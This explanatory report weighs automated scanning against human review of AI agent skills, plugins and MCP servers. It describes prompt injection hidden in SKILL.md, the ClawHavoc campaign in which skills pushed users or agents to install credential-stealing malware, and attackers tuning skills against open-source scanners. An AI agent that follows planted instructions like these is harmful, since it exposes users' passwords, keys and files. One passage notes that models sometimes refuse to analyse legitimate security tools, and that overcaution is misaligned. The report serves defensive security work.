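# Whether automated scanning can replace human review of AI agent extensions

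## What an agent dependency is and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer through tools such as a command line, files and web requests. An agent dependency is any third-party component that an agent loads and acts on. Most are skills, plugins or MCP servers. Users install them to extend their agents and find them in public catalogues called registries, such as skills.sh or ClawHub, which serves an agent called OpenClaw. Users mostly do not know the publishers, but a dependency usually has the same access as the agent, which can include the user's files, saved passwords and network connection.

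Registries and security companies have responded with scanners, programs that inspect a dependency and return a verdict without human review. Scanners are fast and inexpensive to run, and some registries now hold far more items than any staff could read. People disagree about whether a scanner's verdict is enough on its own.

### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed the format and released it as an open standard in December 2025. The only required part is a text file named SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and the instructions. The standard's website, Agent Skills, lists scripts, reference documents and templates as optional.

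At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a task seems to match a description, it reads the full SKILL.md and follows the instructions, which may involve opening other files or running scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF forms that includes a script to extract the form fields. The agent can run that script without loading its text, so a skill can put code on the user's machine that neither the user nor the model has read.

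A plugin packages several components as one unit. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin can hold skills, definitions of subordinate agents, MCP servers and hooks. Hooks are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as after every edit, without the model deciding to run them. The software company Red Hat (2026) points out in its guide to plugin security that a hook tied to the start of a session runs every time, before the user types anything.

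An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and outside software. Some servers run on the user's own machine, and Red Hat warns that these may execute any code. Others run on someone else's machine, so the user installs little more than an address, and the operator can change what the server returns without modifying any installed file.

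Installing any of these amounts to running a stranger's code with the user's own permissions. Anthropic warns in the Claude Code documentation that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you", and the warning covers its official marketplace as well as third-party ones. Whether a dependency is safe to install also depends on where the agent runs, because that affects how much harm a bad one can do. According to Pluto Security, a vendor in this field, the same skill runs inside a sandbox when a developer uses it through Claude's API, but with the full privileges of the host machine in Claude Code.

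### Instructions that a model carries out

Developers have long installed strangers' code from package registries such as npm and PyPI, and agent skills carry some of the same risks. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) lists five points at which a skill exposes its user to harm. Two also exist for ordinary packages, and the other three arise only because an agent is involved.

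In an ordinary package, everything that acts is code, but much of a skill's program is prose, and a language model decides what the prose means and which commands to issue. According to the same paper, SKILL.md documents a command with blanks in it, which the agent fills with material from the user's request or from outside content. The host software runs the finished command with the user's privileges, and the output goes back into the model's conversation, where it can influence the next step. A person or scanner inspecting the folder beforehand can't see the finished command or its output, because neither exists yet.

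SKILL.md deserves the most suspicion of any file in a skill, even though it looks like documentation, because the model reads it at every use, while Claude Code does not run a skill's setup script automatically. Red Hat accordingly treats approving a change to SKILL.md as approving an addition to the model's instructions. A hostile sentence there is prompt injection, meaning text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it comes from a source the user has already chosen to trust. The attack needs no software vulnerability. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that nothing separates a skill from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through accounts in which the agent is already logged in.

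Such text is hard to judge because the same instruction can be legitimate in one skill and theft in another. A skill that deploys software to a cloud service has a reason to read cloud credentials, but a skill that converts recipes does not. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a study of disagreement between scanners, argues that an analysis has to cover intent, disclosure, authority and the movement of data as well as executable code. Red Hat concludes that skill files have no automated defence at all. That is fair for the tools it recommends for plugin repositories, which look for leaked secrets and dangerous code patterns, but too strong for scanners that at least use a language model to assess the text.

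### From publication to update

Suppose someone writes a skill that summarizes long PDF reports and publishes it on ClawHub, where a stranger later installs it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) divides the life of such a skill into four phases, while *Agent Skill Security* (2026) divides it into six stages, each with its own trust boundary. For checking a skill, the useful divisions are the points where something could intervene. A check that can stop an installation is a gate.

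**Publication.** Anyone with an old enough GitHub account can upload to ClawHub, according to OpenClaw. Each upload creates a version record that never changes. At this point, a check can examine the dependency's provenance, meaning verifiable evidence of who published it and what source they built it from. Red Hat describes two provenance tools for software packages. Trusted Publishing replaces long-lived passwords with short-lived credentials tied to one repository, and Sigstore signs a release and records the signature in a public log. Such evidence can expose an impostor who uploads under someone else's name, but it can't show whether a correctly identified publisher means well.

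**Listing.** The skill now gets a public page with its files, description, claimed source and scan status, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*. Scanners usually act here first. ClawHub automatically checks the files and declared requirements, looking in particular for mismatches between what a skill declares and what it appears to do, such as using an access key it never mentions. ClawHub can hold a suspect release back from search and installation, users can report one, and moderators can intervene. Other catalogues use human reviewers at this stage. Cursor, a coding tool that works with a small group of trusted plugin partners, promises in *Marketplace security* to review every plugin manually before listing it. ClawHub had 66,157 public skills on 20 April 2026, according to *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), so reviewing every skill manually there would be a much larger task.

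**Installation** is the last chance to check a skill before it reaches the user's machine. A scanner can run again and return a block-or-allow verdict, and a cautious user can first run the skill in an isolated environment to watch what it does (a sandbox trial). A person can also read the files, though the software does not always make that easy. In Claude Code, the usual install command opens a pane that lists the skills, hooks and servers in a plugin. For plugins from a local or custom marketplace, Anthropic says, the pane may show only a notice that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. Plugins can also declare other plugins they depend on, which Claude Code installs at the same time, so the user consents to the whole bundle at once.

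**Loading and running.** The agent loads the summary skill when a task calls for it, without a new check and largely without anyone watching. Confinement can still protect the user by limiting the files, secrets and network addresses that a running dependency can reach. If the summary skill can read only one folder and has no network access, a hidden instruction to send passwords to an outsider fails even if every earlier check missed it. Confinement is the only protection on this path that does not depend on someone having judged the skill correctly.

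When the author releases an update, every earlier check needs repeating because it covered only the old files. By default, Claude Code automatically updates plugins from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces, but not from community or third-party ones. Users can avoid unchecked updates by pinning the installation, which fixes it to one exact version.

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, who built their own detector, conclude in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) that no single stage allows full validation of a skill. A check before the skill runs cannot observe its behaviour, and a check afterwards is too late to prevent it.

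### ClawHavoc

The best-documented abuse of an agent registry, ClawHub, became public in early February 2026. The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12 per cent. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit and narrates the report, and Oren Yomtov, the researcher who ran the agent, validated every finding. Of the malicious skills, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

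The skills posed as things people were likely to want, and Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 34 trading bots for the betting site Polymarket. Another 29 had names similar to ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped it. The skills had professional-looking documentation that told users they first had to install another program from outside the registry. That program was malware. On Apple computers it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for 500 to 1,000 dollars a month. It can steal passwords from the system keychain, browser data, the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, Telegram sessions, documents, and the SSH keys used to log in to remote machines. Koi's report does not include a victim count.

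Accounts differ on who was meant to carry out the false setup step. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes instructions to users, while Unit 42 and Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* describe instructions to the agent. Both are plausible, since people and agents read the same file. The second is more worrying, because an agent allowed to use the command line might complete the installation without the user noticing there was a decision to make.

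VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus engines, traced 314 malicious skills to one publisher and examined one of them, a supposed Yahoo Finance tool, in detail. No antivirus engine flagged the file, which contained almost no code. "The malware is the workflow", the company wrote. VirusTotal's own automated analysis, which uses a language model to summarise what a skill would lead to, did identify the danger.

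ClawHavoc also does not show a scanner failing to block malicious skills, because the screening came later. According to Unit 42, the February findings led ClawHub to bring in VirusTotal and a tool called ClawScan and to block downloads of skills that they flagged as malicious. By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824, in a registry that had grown past 10,700. *From Instructions to Exploits* found a much lower share in the April snapshot, with 627 confirmed cases, or just under 1 per cent. Only 23 of those were still identifiable in the registry in July, and it is unclear from their disappearance who or what removed the others. The two shares do not establish a trend, because the April study manually reviewed only the 2,473 candidates that its own detection tool had selected, so its total is closer to a minimum. Between February and May, after screening was introduced,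 Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

### What a scanner's pass would have to mean

A gate can miss an attack by letting a malicious dependency through, or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of malicious dependencies that the gate flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless dependencies that it flags.

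A scanner's detection rate and false alarm rate mean little without each other, since a scanner that flagged everything would never miss an attack. Truong-Le and colleagues ran Skill Scanner, an open-source tool from the network company Cisco, on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. In its default configuration the tool had a detection rate of 0.91, or 73 of the 80 malicious skills, so it missed seven. It also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless skills, a false alarm rate of 55 per cent. On the same skills, their own system missed 12 attacks and raised five false alarms.

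How much a scanner's errors matter depends on the other safeguards in place. If a person reviews whatever the scanner flags, a false alarm takes some of that person's time. If the dependency runs under confinement, a missed attack may not reach anything worth stealing. When the scanner is the sole gate, meaning the only check that can stop an installation, nobody can overrule it, so each false alarm keeps out a useful tool. Without confinement, each missed attack also lets a stranger's program run with the user's own access.

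Almost everyone in this debate agrees that scanning is worth doing. The open question is whether a scanner's pass is enough to install a dependency with the agent's ordinary permissions when nobody on the installing side has read it. For the answer to be yes, the scanner must have low false-positive and false-negative rates on the mix of skills that a registry actually contains. Its detection rate must also hold up when attackers can test their skills against the same scanner before publishing, and the files it passed must be the files that the agent later runs.

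## The case for letting scanners decide

The case for letting a scanner decide alone is easier to find in how some products work than in what their makers have written. In February 2026 ClawHub began approving skills automatically whenever a language model judged them benign, and Anthropic now installs skills in much the same way for organisations on its Enterprise plan. Both companies tell users not to treat a pass as proof of safety. The best argument for relying on scanners anyway is that registries are large and detection has recently improved. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how a scanner reaches a verdict.

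### How a scanner reaches a verdict

Skill Scanner, the open-source tool that Truong-Le and colleagues tested, is a convenient example because Cisco publishes how it works. According to Cisco's *Architecture*, the program starts by parsing SKILL.md, finding every other file in the folder, sorting the files by type and unpacking any archives. It then scans the skill in two phases. Fixed rules run first, and then a language model examines the skill along with a summary of what the rules found.

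The simplest check looks for known malware. The scanner computes a hash of a file, a short fingerprint of its contents, and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. A match with known malware is close to conclusive, but the lookup can't detect malware that nobody has submitted before. In Cisco's tool, this check covers only binary files, such as compiled programs, and runs only if the user supplies a VirusTotal access key.

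Rules for text and code apply more broadly. The default scan searches all of a skill's files for patterns associated with attacks. Some are plain text patterns, and others are written in YARA, a language malware analysts use to describe families of files by the strings and bytes they share. A rule might match a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it, or a sentence that tells a model to ignore its earlier instructions. Rules run quickly, and anyone can see which line triggered which rule. But they match text regardless of its purpose, so a security tutorial that quotes a dangerous command can trigger the same rule as a skill that uses it.

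Taint analysis, which traces data through code, comes closer to checking what a program does. The scanner marks a value that comes from a sensitive place, such as a password file, and follows it through the program. If the value reaches a risky operation, such as a network request, the scanner records a finding. Many harmless scripts read a key or open a connection, but a script that sends the key over the connection deserves a closer look. By default, Cisco's tool traces data only through shell pipelines, which are chains of commands in which each passes its output to the next. According to Cisco's *Skill Scanner*, tracing through Python files needs a separate option.

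The language model is also optional. It receives SKILL.md, the scripts, a list of the files and the most serious findings from the first phase. This is the only step that can judge whether a request fits a skill's purpose. A model may give different answers on different runs, so Cisco offers a consensus mode, described in its *FAQ*, that runs the model several times and keeps only the findings that appear in a majority of runs.

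The scanner then merges everything into one report. It removes duplicate findings, assigns each a severity and applies a policy, which the user can set to strict, balanced or permissive. A second model can discard combined findings that look like false alarms. The scanner also lowers a separate score, called analyzability, when a skill contains files it cannot inspect. Finally, the user can choose a severity at which the scan fails, so that the report gives a pass-or-fail result.

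A scanner's verdict depends partly on evidence and partly on choices someone made beforehand. The default scan doesn't use a language model, so it can report "no findings" even though nothing assessed what the instructions mean.

### ClawHub's pipeline from upload to verdict

ClawHub's first automated pipeline relied entirely on VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packed each new skill into a ZIP file in a uniform way, so that the same contents always produced the same hash, and looked up that hash on VirusTotal. If VirusTotal already had an analysis, ClawHub used it. Otherwise it uploaded the whole bundle to Code Insight, VirusTotal's model-based analysis, which runs on Google's Gemini 3 Flash according to VirusTotal (2026). The model read SKILL.md first, then any scripts and resources that file mentioned, and summarised what the skill would do. The summary covered whether the skill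 downloaded and ran outside code, accessed sensitive data, used the network or contained instructions that could push an agent into unsafe behaviour.

ClawHub acted on one model's verdict without human involvement. It approved skills judged benign, attached a warning to suspicious ones but left them available, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. A person became involved only if someone complained. A publisher who disagreed with a verdict could write to OpenClaw, which promised to review the case.

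By the end of May, ClawHub had a more elaborate arrangement. *ClawHub Security Signals*, a paper by staff at the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, describes three scanners that examined each skill. One applied static rules. VirusTotal contributed results from about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services. NVIDIA's SkillSpector looked at the skill's instructions and declared capabilities. ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, then combined their output with provenance, metadata and moderation history, and issued one verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.

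A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 99.6 per cent of skills, combined the three scanners' results. ClawScan reported high confidence in 87.1 per cent of its verdicts, but nobody has published a check of those verdicts against human judgement, which is why the paper calls them a "silver standard". It also reports that the scanners seldom flagged the same skills, so the merging step settles many disagreements.

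ClawHub has since changed its set of scanners again. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists SkillSpector, ClawScan's own risk analysis and A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab that supplies evidence but cannot block a skill by itself. VirusTotal is not listed, and OpenClaw elsewhere describes VirusTotal's results as telemetry that does not replace ClawHub's own analysis. When OpenClaw found that A.I.G could not inspect one type of compiled file, ClawHub rejected any skill containing such files until Tencent released a fix. Rejecting what a scanner cannot examine is a sensible rule for any automated gate, though it also blocks skills from honest publishers who use those files.

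The audit's main test is still whether a skill's contents match what it declares. The audit reports a risk level, which describes how much power the skill has when used as intended, and a separate status, which indicates how the user should respond. In OpenClaw's example, a publishing skill that works as described but can act through the user's account has medium risk and the status "Review". A "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk.

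### Anthropic's scanning for organisations

Anthropic's version applies inside organisations, where an administrator can set the rules. When someone uploads or edits a third-party skill or plugin, Claude reviews the contents for signs of malicious behaviour and returns pass, warn or fail. Most scans take one or two minutes, according to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. An item that passes installs with no extra message, but if it gets a warning, the user has to acknowledge a caution banner first.

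A fail blocks the item, and the person who uploaded it can't override the block unless they are an owner of the organisation or hold a specific permission. An override covers only the version the administrator allowed, and Claude scans each new version. This handles updates better than a one-time approval, which would carry over to later versions.

The feature is available only on Enterprise plans. It is on by default for organisations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026, and administrators of other Enterprise organisations can switch it on at no extra cost. Administrators can also limit it to certain roles, so colleagues may not have the same protection.

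Scanning has substantial exclusions. It does not cover MCP servers or skills that reach the organisation through a connected MCP server. Anything installed before the organisation turned scanning on stays in use without being scanned. Skills that users create with Claude are also exempt, and Anthropic relies on the model's built-in safeguards for those.

Scanning also leaves out organisations with some of the strictest requirements for handling data: those that manage their own encryption keys, those that have an agreement under which Anthropic retains none of their data, and those that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. This is presumably because a scan has to process a copy of the contents.

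Leaving out remote MCP servers, which can change after any scan, is easier to defend than leaving out local ones, whose files a scanner could inspect. Cisco has a separate program for servers, mcp-scanner, according to its *Your Agent Trusts Things You Never Approved*.

### The arithmetic of reading everything

The usual argument for automation starts with the number of listings. *ClawHub Security Signals* counted 67,453 skills with a verdict on 31 May 2026. At ten minutes each, reading them all once would take a reviewer about 11,200 hours.

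The amount of reading is a weaker argument for scanners than it sounds. A full-time employee works roughly 1,800 hours a year, so six people could review the whole registry in a year at ten minutes per skill. A large company could afford that, but a foundation running a free catalogue might not. Ten minutes is a guess, and while it may be more than a one-page skill needs, it is too little for many others. About a fifth of the skills in the snapshot came with bundled files, 58,516 in all, and a proper review would include those.

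ClawHub's growth is a stronger argument for scanners. The registry went from 2,857 skills at the time of Koi's audit to 66,157 on 20 April, about eleven weeks later. Reviewing the new skills at ten minutes each would have taken around 24 full-time reviewers, whom OpenClaw would have had to find and train during a malware campaign. Between 20 April and 31 May, the total rose by only about 1,300, which one person could have reviewed. The two counts come from different collections, so the comparison is rough. Neither increase includes updates to existing skills or listings that ClawHub removed in the meantime.

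ClawHub is also far from the largest catalogue. *From Instructions to Exploits* reports more than 963,000 skills for skills.sh and over 2.27 million collected files for another site, SkillsMP. These totals depend heavily on how each site gathers its listings, but at face value, reviewing each skills.sh entry for ten minutes would take about 160,000 hours, or nearly ninety working years. No registry that size will have people review every listing, and for most listings the realistic alternative to a scanner is no check before installation.

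### Speed, consistency and repeated scans

In the sample output in Cisco's *Quick Start*, a clean scan of a simple arithmetic skill takes 0.12 seconds. At that pace, one machine could scan ClawHub's May snapshot in a little over two hours. Real skills are often larger, and using a language model to scan them adds time, but a registry can run many scans at once. Speed matters most when an agent finds and installs a skill in the middle of a task, since waiting a day for a reviewer would hold up the work.

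Scanners that use rules are also consistent, because rules give the same result on the same files every time. A scanner can apply one list of capabilities to an entire registry. Unit 42's BIV tool compares what a skill declares with what its code and instructions do, across tens of thousands of skills. It uses a fixed list of 29 capabilities in seven families, such as network access and credential handling. Two human reviewers working separately would find it hard to keep to the same list over that many skills.

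Model-based scanners are less consistent. *From Instructions to Exploits* ran several scanners with five different language models on the same 234 skills. Depending on the model, the detection rate ranged from 81 to 98 per cent for Cisco's tool and from 62 to 94 per cent for A.I.G. Changing the underlying model can change the verdicts as much as changing the scanner. Anthropic stores results, so an unchanged skill gets the same verdict when it is uploaded again, even if that verdict was wrong.

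Automation's clearest advantage is in rechecking old listings. A published version on ClawHub never changes, but malware databases grow and detection models improve, so a later scan may find something an earlier one missed. ClawHub's February pipeline rescanned every active skill each day. Human reviewers would have to repeat their reviews from the beginning, which nobody proposes. The advantage depends on rescans being run, however, and Anthropic's tool doesn't scan items that an organisation installed before turning it on.

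### Better detectors

Scanners have improved enough this year that older results may understate what they can do. Two research systems show where the work is heading, and they use language models in opposite ways.

#### Locate-and-Judge

Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, start from the observation that a hostile instruction works only if the model pays attention to it. Attention here means the numerical weights a language model assigns as it processes text, which determine how much each part of the text influences the next step. A hostile line buried in pages of ordinary documentation should still attract a good deal of this weight, or the agent would not act on it.

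Their detector, Locate-and-Judge, uses this in two stages. A parser first splits the skill into pieces such as paragraphs, list items and code blocks. A very small model then processes the whole skill. The system averages the attention each word fragment receives across the model's last four layers, then scores each piece by adding up the averages within it. Only the five highest-scoring pieces go to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which estimates the probability that each contains a malicious instruction. If any estimate exceeds a preset threshold, the system flags the skill.

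The researchers ran the system on 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, including ClawHub. They estimated that the larger model cost 34 dollars to run, compared with 76 dollars if it had read every skill in full. These figures do not support the order-of-magnitude savings claimed in the paper's abstract, and either sum is trivial for a registry. The more interesting result is that the system found more problems than the larger model did when it read every skill in full.

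Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious. Locate-and-Judge had found 109 of them, and the same model reading the full content had found 81. The difference came from skills that disguised a harmful function as something useful. Locate-and-Judge found 68 of these 82 skills, and full reading found 37. Full reading did slightly better on openly malicious skills, finding 44 of 49, while Locate-and-Judge found 41. Harmless text in a long document apparently makes the model judge less accurately, and showing it a few selected pieces avoids that.

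The figure of 109 out of 131 is not a detection rate, because the 131 include only skills that at least one method flagged and so leave out any attack that both missed. The 83 per cent precision figure also excludes the 121 of 359 skills on which the two reviewers did not agree. In the researchers' laboratory test, where they knew in advance which skills were malicious, the same configuration found 11 of 21, or 52 per cent, with no false alarms. The larger model without the first stage found 10. These samples are too small to confirm the advantage seen in the marketplaces, but the 52 per cent detection rate is the better guide to how many attacks the system misses, at least for the kinds of attack in the test.

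Each method also caught things the other missed. Locate-and-Judge alone found 50 of the 131, and full reading alone found 22, of which 13 were malicious installers that the parser had failed to separate from the surrounding text. Running both would still cost very little. Neither would be enough for a gate, because the system focuses on instructions and does not target separate scripts, which Etteib and colleagues leave to other tools.

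They also compared their system with existing scanners on 65 malicious and 13 harmless skills from the reviewed set. Locate-and-Judge found 62 of the malicious skills, SkillSpector 13 and Cisco's scanner 10. Locate-and-Judge also flagged seven of the harmless skills, while Cisco's scanner flagged none. The comparison favours Locate-and-Judge, because its own flags had helped to select the skills. Cisco's scanner found only 15 per cent of the malicious skills here, against 91 per cent in the test by Truong-Le and colleagues. A scanner's detection rate evidently depends so much on its settings and on the collection of skills that a registry cannot know what to expect from a single published figure.

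#### Program analysis across prose and code

*From Instructions to Exploits*, published in October 2026, presents SCS, a detector that gives the language model a narrower job. The model translates the instructions in SKILL.md into short program statements drawn from a fixed list of operations, such as reading a file, running a command or sending data over the network. Ordinary software checks each statement and sends invalid ones back for correction. SCS then joins the translated instructions and the skill's scripts into one graph that shows how data moves between them. It can trace a file from an instruction to open it to a script that transmits it, even if neither part looks suspicious by itself.

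Every value in the graph carries three properties. Trust has four levels, from fully trusted to external data. Sensitivity has five, from public to secret. The third property is a set of capabilities, recording the operations that produced the value. When two values combine, the result takes the less trusted level, the more sensitive level and all the capabilities of both. If the trust and sensitivity levels are numbered so that a higher number means more risk, the combination of (t₁, s₁, c₁) and (t₂, s₂, c₂) is

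(max(t₁, t₂), max(s₁, s₂), c₁ ∪ c₂).

SCS passes these properties along the graph until nothing changes, then applies fixed rules. One rule reports a risk when a value marked as sensitive reaches an operation that sends data out. A model helps with one ambiguous case, deciding whether text about overriding an agent's safety rules is a real instruction or a quotation. Otherwise the verdict follows from the graph, so a reviewer can inspect the path that led to it.

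The translation was fully correct for 92.5 to 94.5 per cent of 400 human-annotated instruction steps, depending on the language model. On 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, SCS averaged a detection rate of 95.2 per cent and a precision of 80.2 per cent across five models. Cisco's scanner averaged 89.7 and 62.8 per cent on the same skills with the same models.

SCS flagged about 24 per cent of the harmless skills, a figure calculated from the published averages. That would be far too many to reject if SCS were the only check. Across the whole of ClawHub, however, SCS selected only 2,473 of 66,157 skills, or 3.7 per cent. It isn't clear why the rates differ so much. Some of the harmless skills in the test were ClawHub's most installed, and popular skills may ask for more access than the average listing.

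The ClawHub run makes a good case for using scanners to decide which skills people should review. At ten minutes each, the scanner's 2,473 candidates would take about 410 hours to review, compared with 11,000 for the full registry. A single reviewer could finish them in ten weeks. About three quarters were not confirmed as malicious, so blocking every candidate without that review would have wrongly blocked many skills.

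### Who relies on a pass

None of the organisations that run these scanners claims that a pass is enough. When OpenClaw announced automatic approval, it wrote: "This is one layer. More are coming." It also told users that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe. Cisco writes in its scanner's documentation, "Human review remains essential". Anthropic advises organisations to install skills and plugins only from sources they trust, and says that its scan looks for deliberate misuse and will miss a skill that causes harm by accident. *ClawHub Security Signals*, a paper written partly by people who work for the registry, rejects allow-or-block decisions by a single scanner outright.

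Etteib and colleagues come closest to describing a scanner that decides alone. They assume a monitor that sees only the skill, with no information about its author, and must allow or block it in under a second. For their own scan of the marketplaces, however, they chose a threshold on the assumption that a person would review every alarm.

Relying on a scanner therefore mostly means accepting a skill by default unless the scanner flags it. ClawHub's February pipeline automatically approved skills with benign verdicts, Anthropic's installs a skill without further notice once it passes, and a company can set Cisco's tool to block only findings above a chosen severity. In each case, a person gets involved only after the scanner flags something, if at all. People then spend their effort correcting false alarms and none of it finding missed attacks, because the scanner gives them no reason to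 read the skills it wrongly passed.

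## The case for human approval

An organisation can require a person to approve every extension, rather than admitting whatever a scanner passes. The fullest argument for this is *The sorry state of skill distribution* by Trail of Bits, a security consultancy whose researchers got malicious test skills past the scanners of ClawHub, skills.sh and Cisco. Trail of Bits advises organisations to know where dependencies come from, pin them to specific versions, control who can introduce or update them, and not leave that judgement to an automated tool. It also recommends that organisations curate their own catalogues, and strongly discourages using ClawHub or skills.sh for agents that work in sensitive settings.

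Trail of Bits gives three structural reasons for distrusting scanners. Skills mix code, data and prose, which gives attackers a very wide choice of methods. The cost of running models encourages operators to use weaker ones and truncate long files. And an instruction that is harmless in one environment can be very harmful in another. Better engineering can ease the first two problems, and Locate-and-Judge is some evidence that it already has. The third is harder to fix because the scanned files don't include the environment.

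The company tested only a handful of products at one point in time, which isn't enough to support its claim that no amount of scanning or model analysis can reliably detect malicious skills. A scanner's failure also doesn't show that a human reader would have done better. But most of the company's advice doesn't depend on anyone spotting an attack. An attacker can run an open-source scanner privately and adjust a skill until it passes. To get a skill onto a curated list, the attacker has to persuade a particular person, usually from an account with a visible history, and a clumsy attempt may end their chances.

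### Questions the files can't settle

A scanner checks whether files look malicious, but a person approving a dependency can start by asking whether anyone needs it, which is easier to answer. An employer considering the ClawHavoc skills for work machines could have rejected most of them without opening a file, since few jobs call for a cryptocurrency tool or a trading bot. Rejecting a skill also protects against attacks that nobody yet knows how to detect, and it avoids having to review every later update.

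The next question is whether a skill's access fits its purpose. ClawHub's audit already compares a skill's contents with its declared purpose, but it can't account for where a particular user will run the skill. For example, a skill that openly declares that it sends error logs to an outside support service may be fine for a hobby project but cause a serious breach at a hospital whose logs contain patients' names.

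Provenance tools can confirm who published a skill, but a person still has to decide whether that publisher is accountable enough, for example whether it would answer a security report or has a reputation or a contract to lose. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's official skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files include a helper script that loads a compiled library into another program to get around a restriction in some sandboxes. The researchers found it hard to imagine a skill doing anything more suspicious. One rule in Cisco's scanner, run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the behaviour as medium severity, while the model rated it low based on the explanation in the script. A human reviewer could accept the script on better grounds, since Anthropic runs the kind of sandbox the script describes and a customer can ask the company about it. The same script from an unknown account should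 probably be refused. Trail of Bits adds that the workaround leaves an opening for attackers, so reviewers still need to read skills from good publishers.

Reviewers can also refuse anything they can't read. Cursor ships no binaries in its marketplace plugins, and Tenable, a security company, advertises its catalogue for security teams as free of "bundled binaries or black boxes". Software can enforce the same rule. ClawHub rejects file types its scanners can't inspect, and Trail of Bits contributed a strict mode to Cisco's scanner that disallows such files. A person is needed only to decide that the added safety justifies excluding some useful tools.

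The other questions may not always need a person either. Scanners usually check only the files because their operators supply nothing else. Tenable's *Introducing the CyberAgents Exchange AI Inspector* describes a model that already gathers information about a publisher and turns it into a score, and a company could also give a model its data rules and its list of approved tools. The more durable argument for a human approver is that somebody inside the organisation is responsible for the decision, can explain it, and can be asked to reverse it.

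### Three programmes that use human reviewers

Trail of Bits, Cursor and Tenable all involve people in approval, but those people read quite different amounts. Trail of Bits started its *Curated Skills Marketplace* to stop its own staff installing unreviewed plugins, and now shares it publicly. Cursor reviews plugins for users of its coding tool. Tenable runs the CyberAgents Exchange, a catalogue of agents, skills and MCP servers for security work, and gives some listings a deeper review called Exchange Inspector, which uses OpenAI's models.

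| Programme | Who reviews | What they review | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits' curated collection | The company's staff | Every line of hooks and scripts in a submitted skill; other marketplaces as a whole | Any proposed change to the collection; no stated trigger for approved marketplaces |
| Cursor's marketplace | Cursor's staff | Every plugin, for security, data handling and quality | Every update |
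| Tenable's Exchange Inspector | Tenable's researchers, after a scanner and an OpenAI model | Selected listings, including the publisher and the files | Any material change |

Trail of Bits employees can get a new skill in three ways. They can install it from an approved marketplace, request approval of another marketplace, or submit the skill as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues check before accepting. The promise to read every line of hooks and scripts applies to pull requests. The company has also approved ten marketplaces, seven of which belong to others (two to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and four to smaller publishers). Staff install from these directly, so a plugin added after approval could reach them without anyone at Trail of Bits having read it. Approving a marketplace means trusting its owner's judgement, which may be reasonable for a publisher the company knows well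 but is a much weaker check than line-by-line review.

Cursor comes closest to requiring human approval for everything it lists. Its marketplace doesn't pull changes automatically from a plugin's source code, and nothing enters without explicit approval. All plugins must be open source. Authors have to resolve reported problems or risk losing their listing, and Cursor immediately removes any plugin it decides is a danger to users. Even so, it tells users that they install plugins at their own risk and recommends that they read the source first. Cursor also lists plugins only from partners it trusts, whom it chooses before reviewing their work. If its safety record is good, that may be due more to its choice of partners than to its reviews.

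Tenable's catalogue is more open. Anyone can submit a listing, and the code stays in the contributor's repository. By September 2026 the Exchange had more than 100 listings, each with a baseline review. Tenable designed Exchange Inspector to begin with a confidence rating for the publisher. An automated scan follows, and the contributor must resolve whatever it flags before an OpenAI model assesses the submission. Human reviewers also examine the submission. After the source review, Tenable installs it in a clean, isolated environment, using only the documented steps, and compares its behaviour with the documentation. Serious security failures block approval, but reviewers can accept lesser findings if they record a reason and a commitment to follow up.

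Tenable's rule for handling refusals would improve any model-based scanner. Some submissions are legitimate hacking tools, which an ordinary model may refuse to analyse. When that happens, Tenable sends the submission to a model with permission to do more detailed security work, or reconsiders how risky the submission is, rather than treating the refusal as a pass.

The service that launched may be narrower than the design. IT Business Net's *Tenable Uses OpenAI GPT Cyber Models to Advance Agentic Security Review* (2026), a Tenable press release from 8 October, describes a scan, a model assessment and expert review, but doesn't mention the trial run. Tenable said in September that the deeper review was for selected high-risk submissions, but in October that it was for components that had "demonstrated measurable results". Those could be very different groups. The three featured skills all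 work with Tenable's products or come from its own security team, so they provide little evidence of how the process handles submissions from developers with no connection to Tenable.

For everything else on the Exchange, a listing is a weak assurance. Tenable's *The open exchange for cybersecurity AI agents* tells users to review and vet agents before using them in production. Tenable's *Contribute* directs anyone with a security concern about a listing to the repository's owner, who may be the source of the problem. Cursor accepts such reports directly.

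The three programmes show that human approval is practical for a catalogue of modest size. How well it works is unclear, because none of them reports how many submissions it rejected or how many it approved and later found to be malicious.

### Reviewing one skill

Tenable's process covers most of what a careful reviewer would do with the skill that summarizes long PDF reports. *cyberagents-exchange-quality-review* (Echo6Bravo, 2026) adds a more detailed checklist, which a Tenable employee wrote as an unofficial aid for people submitting to the Exchange.

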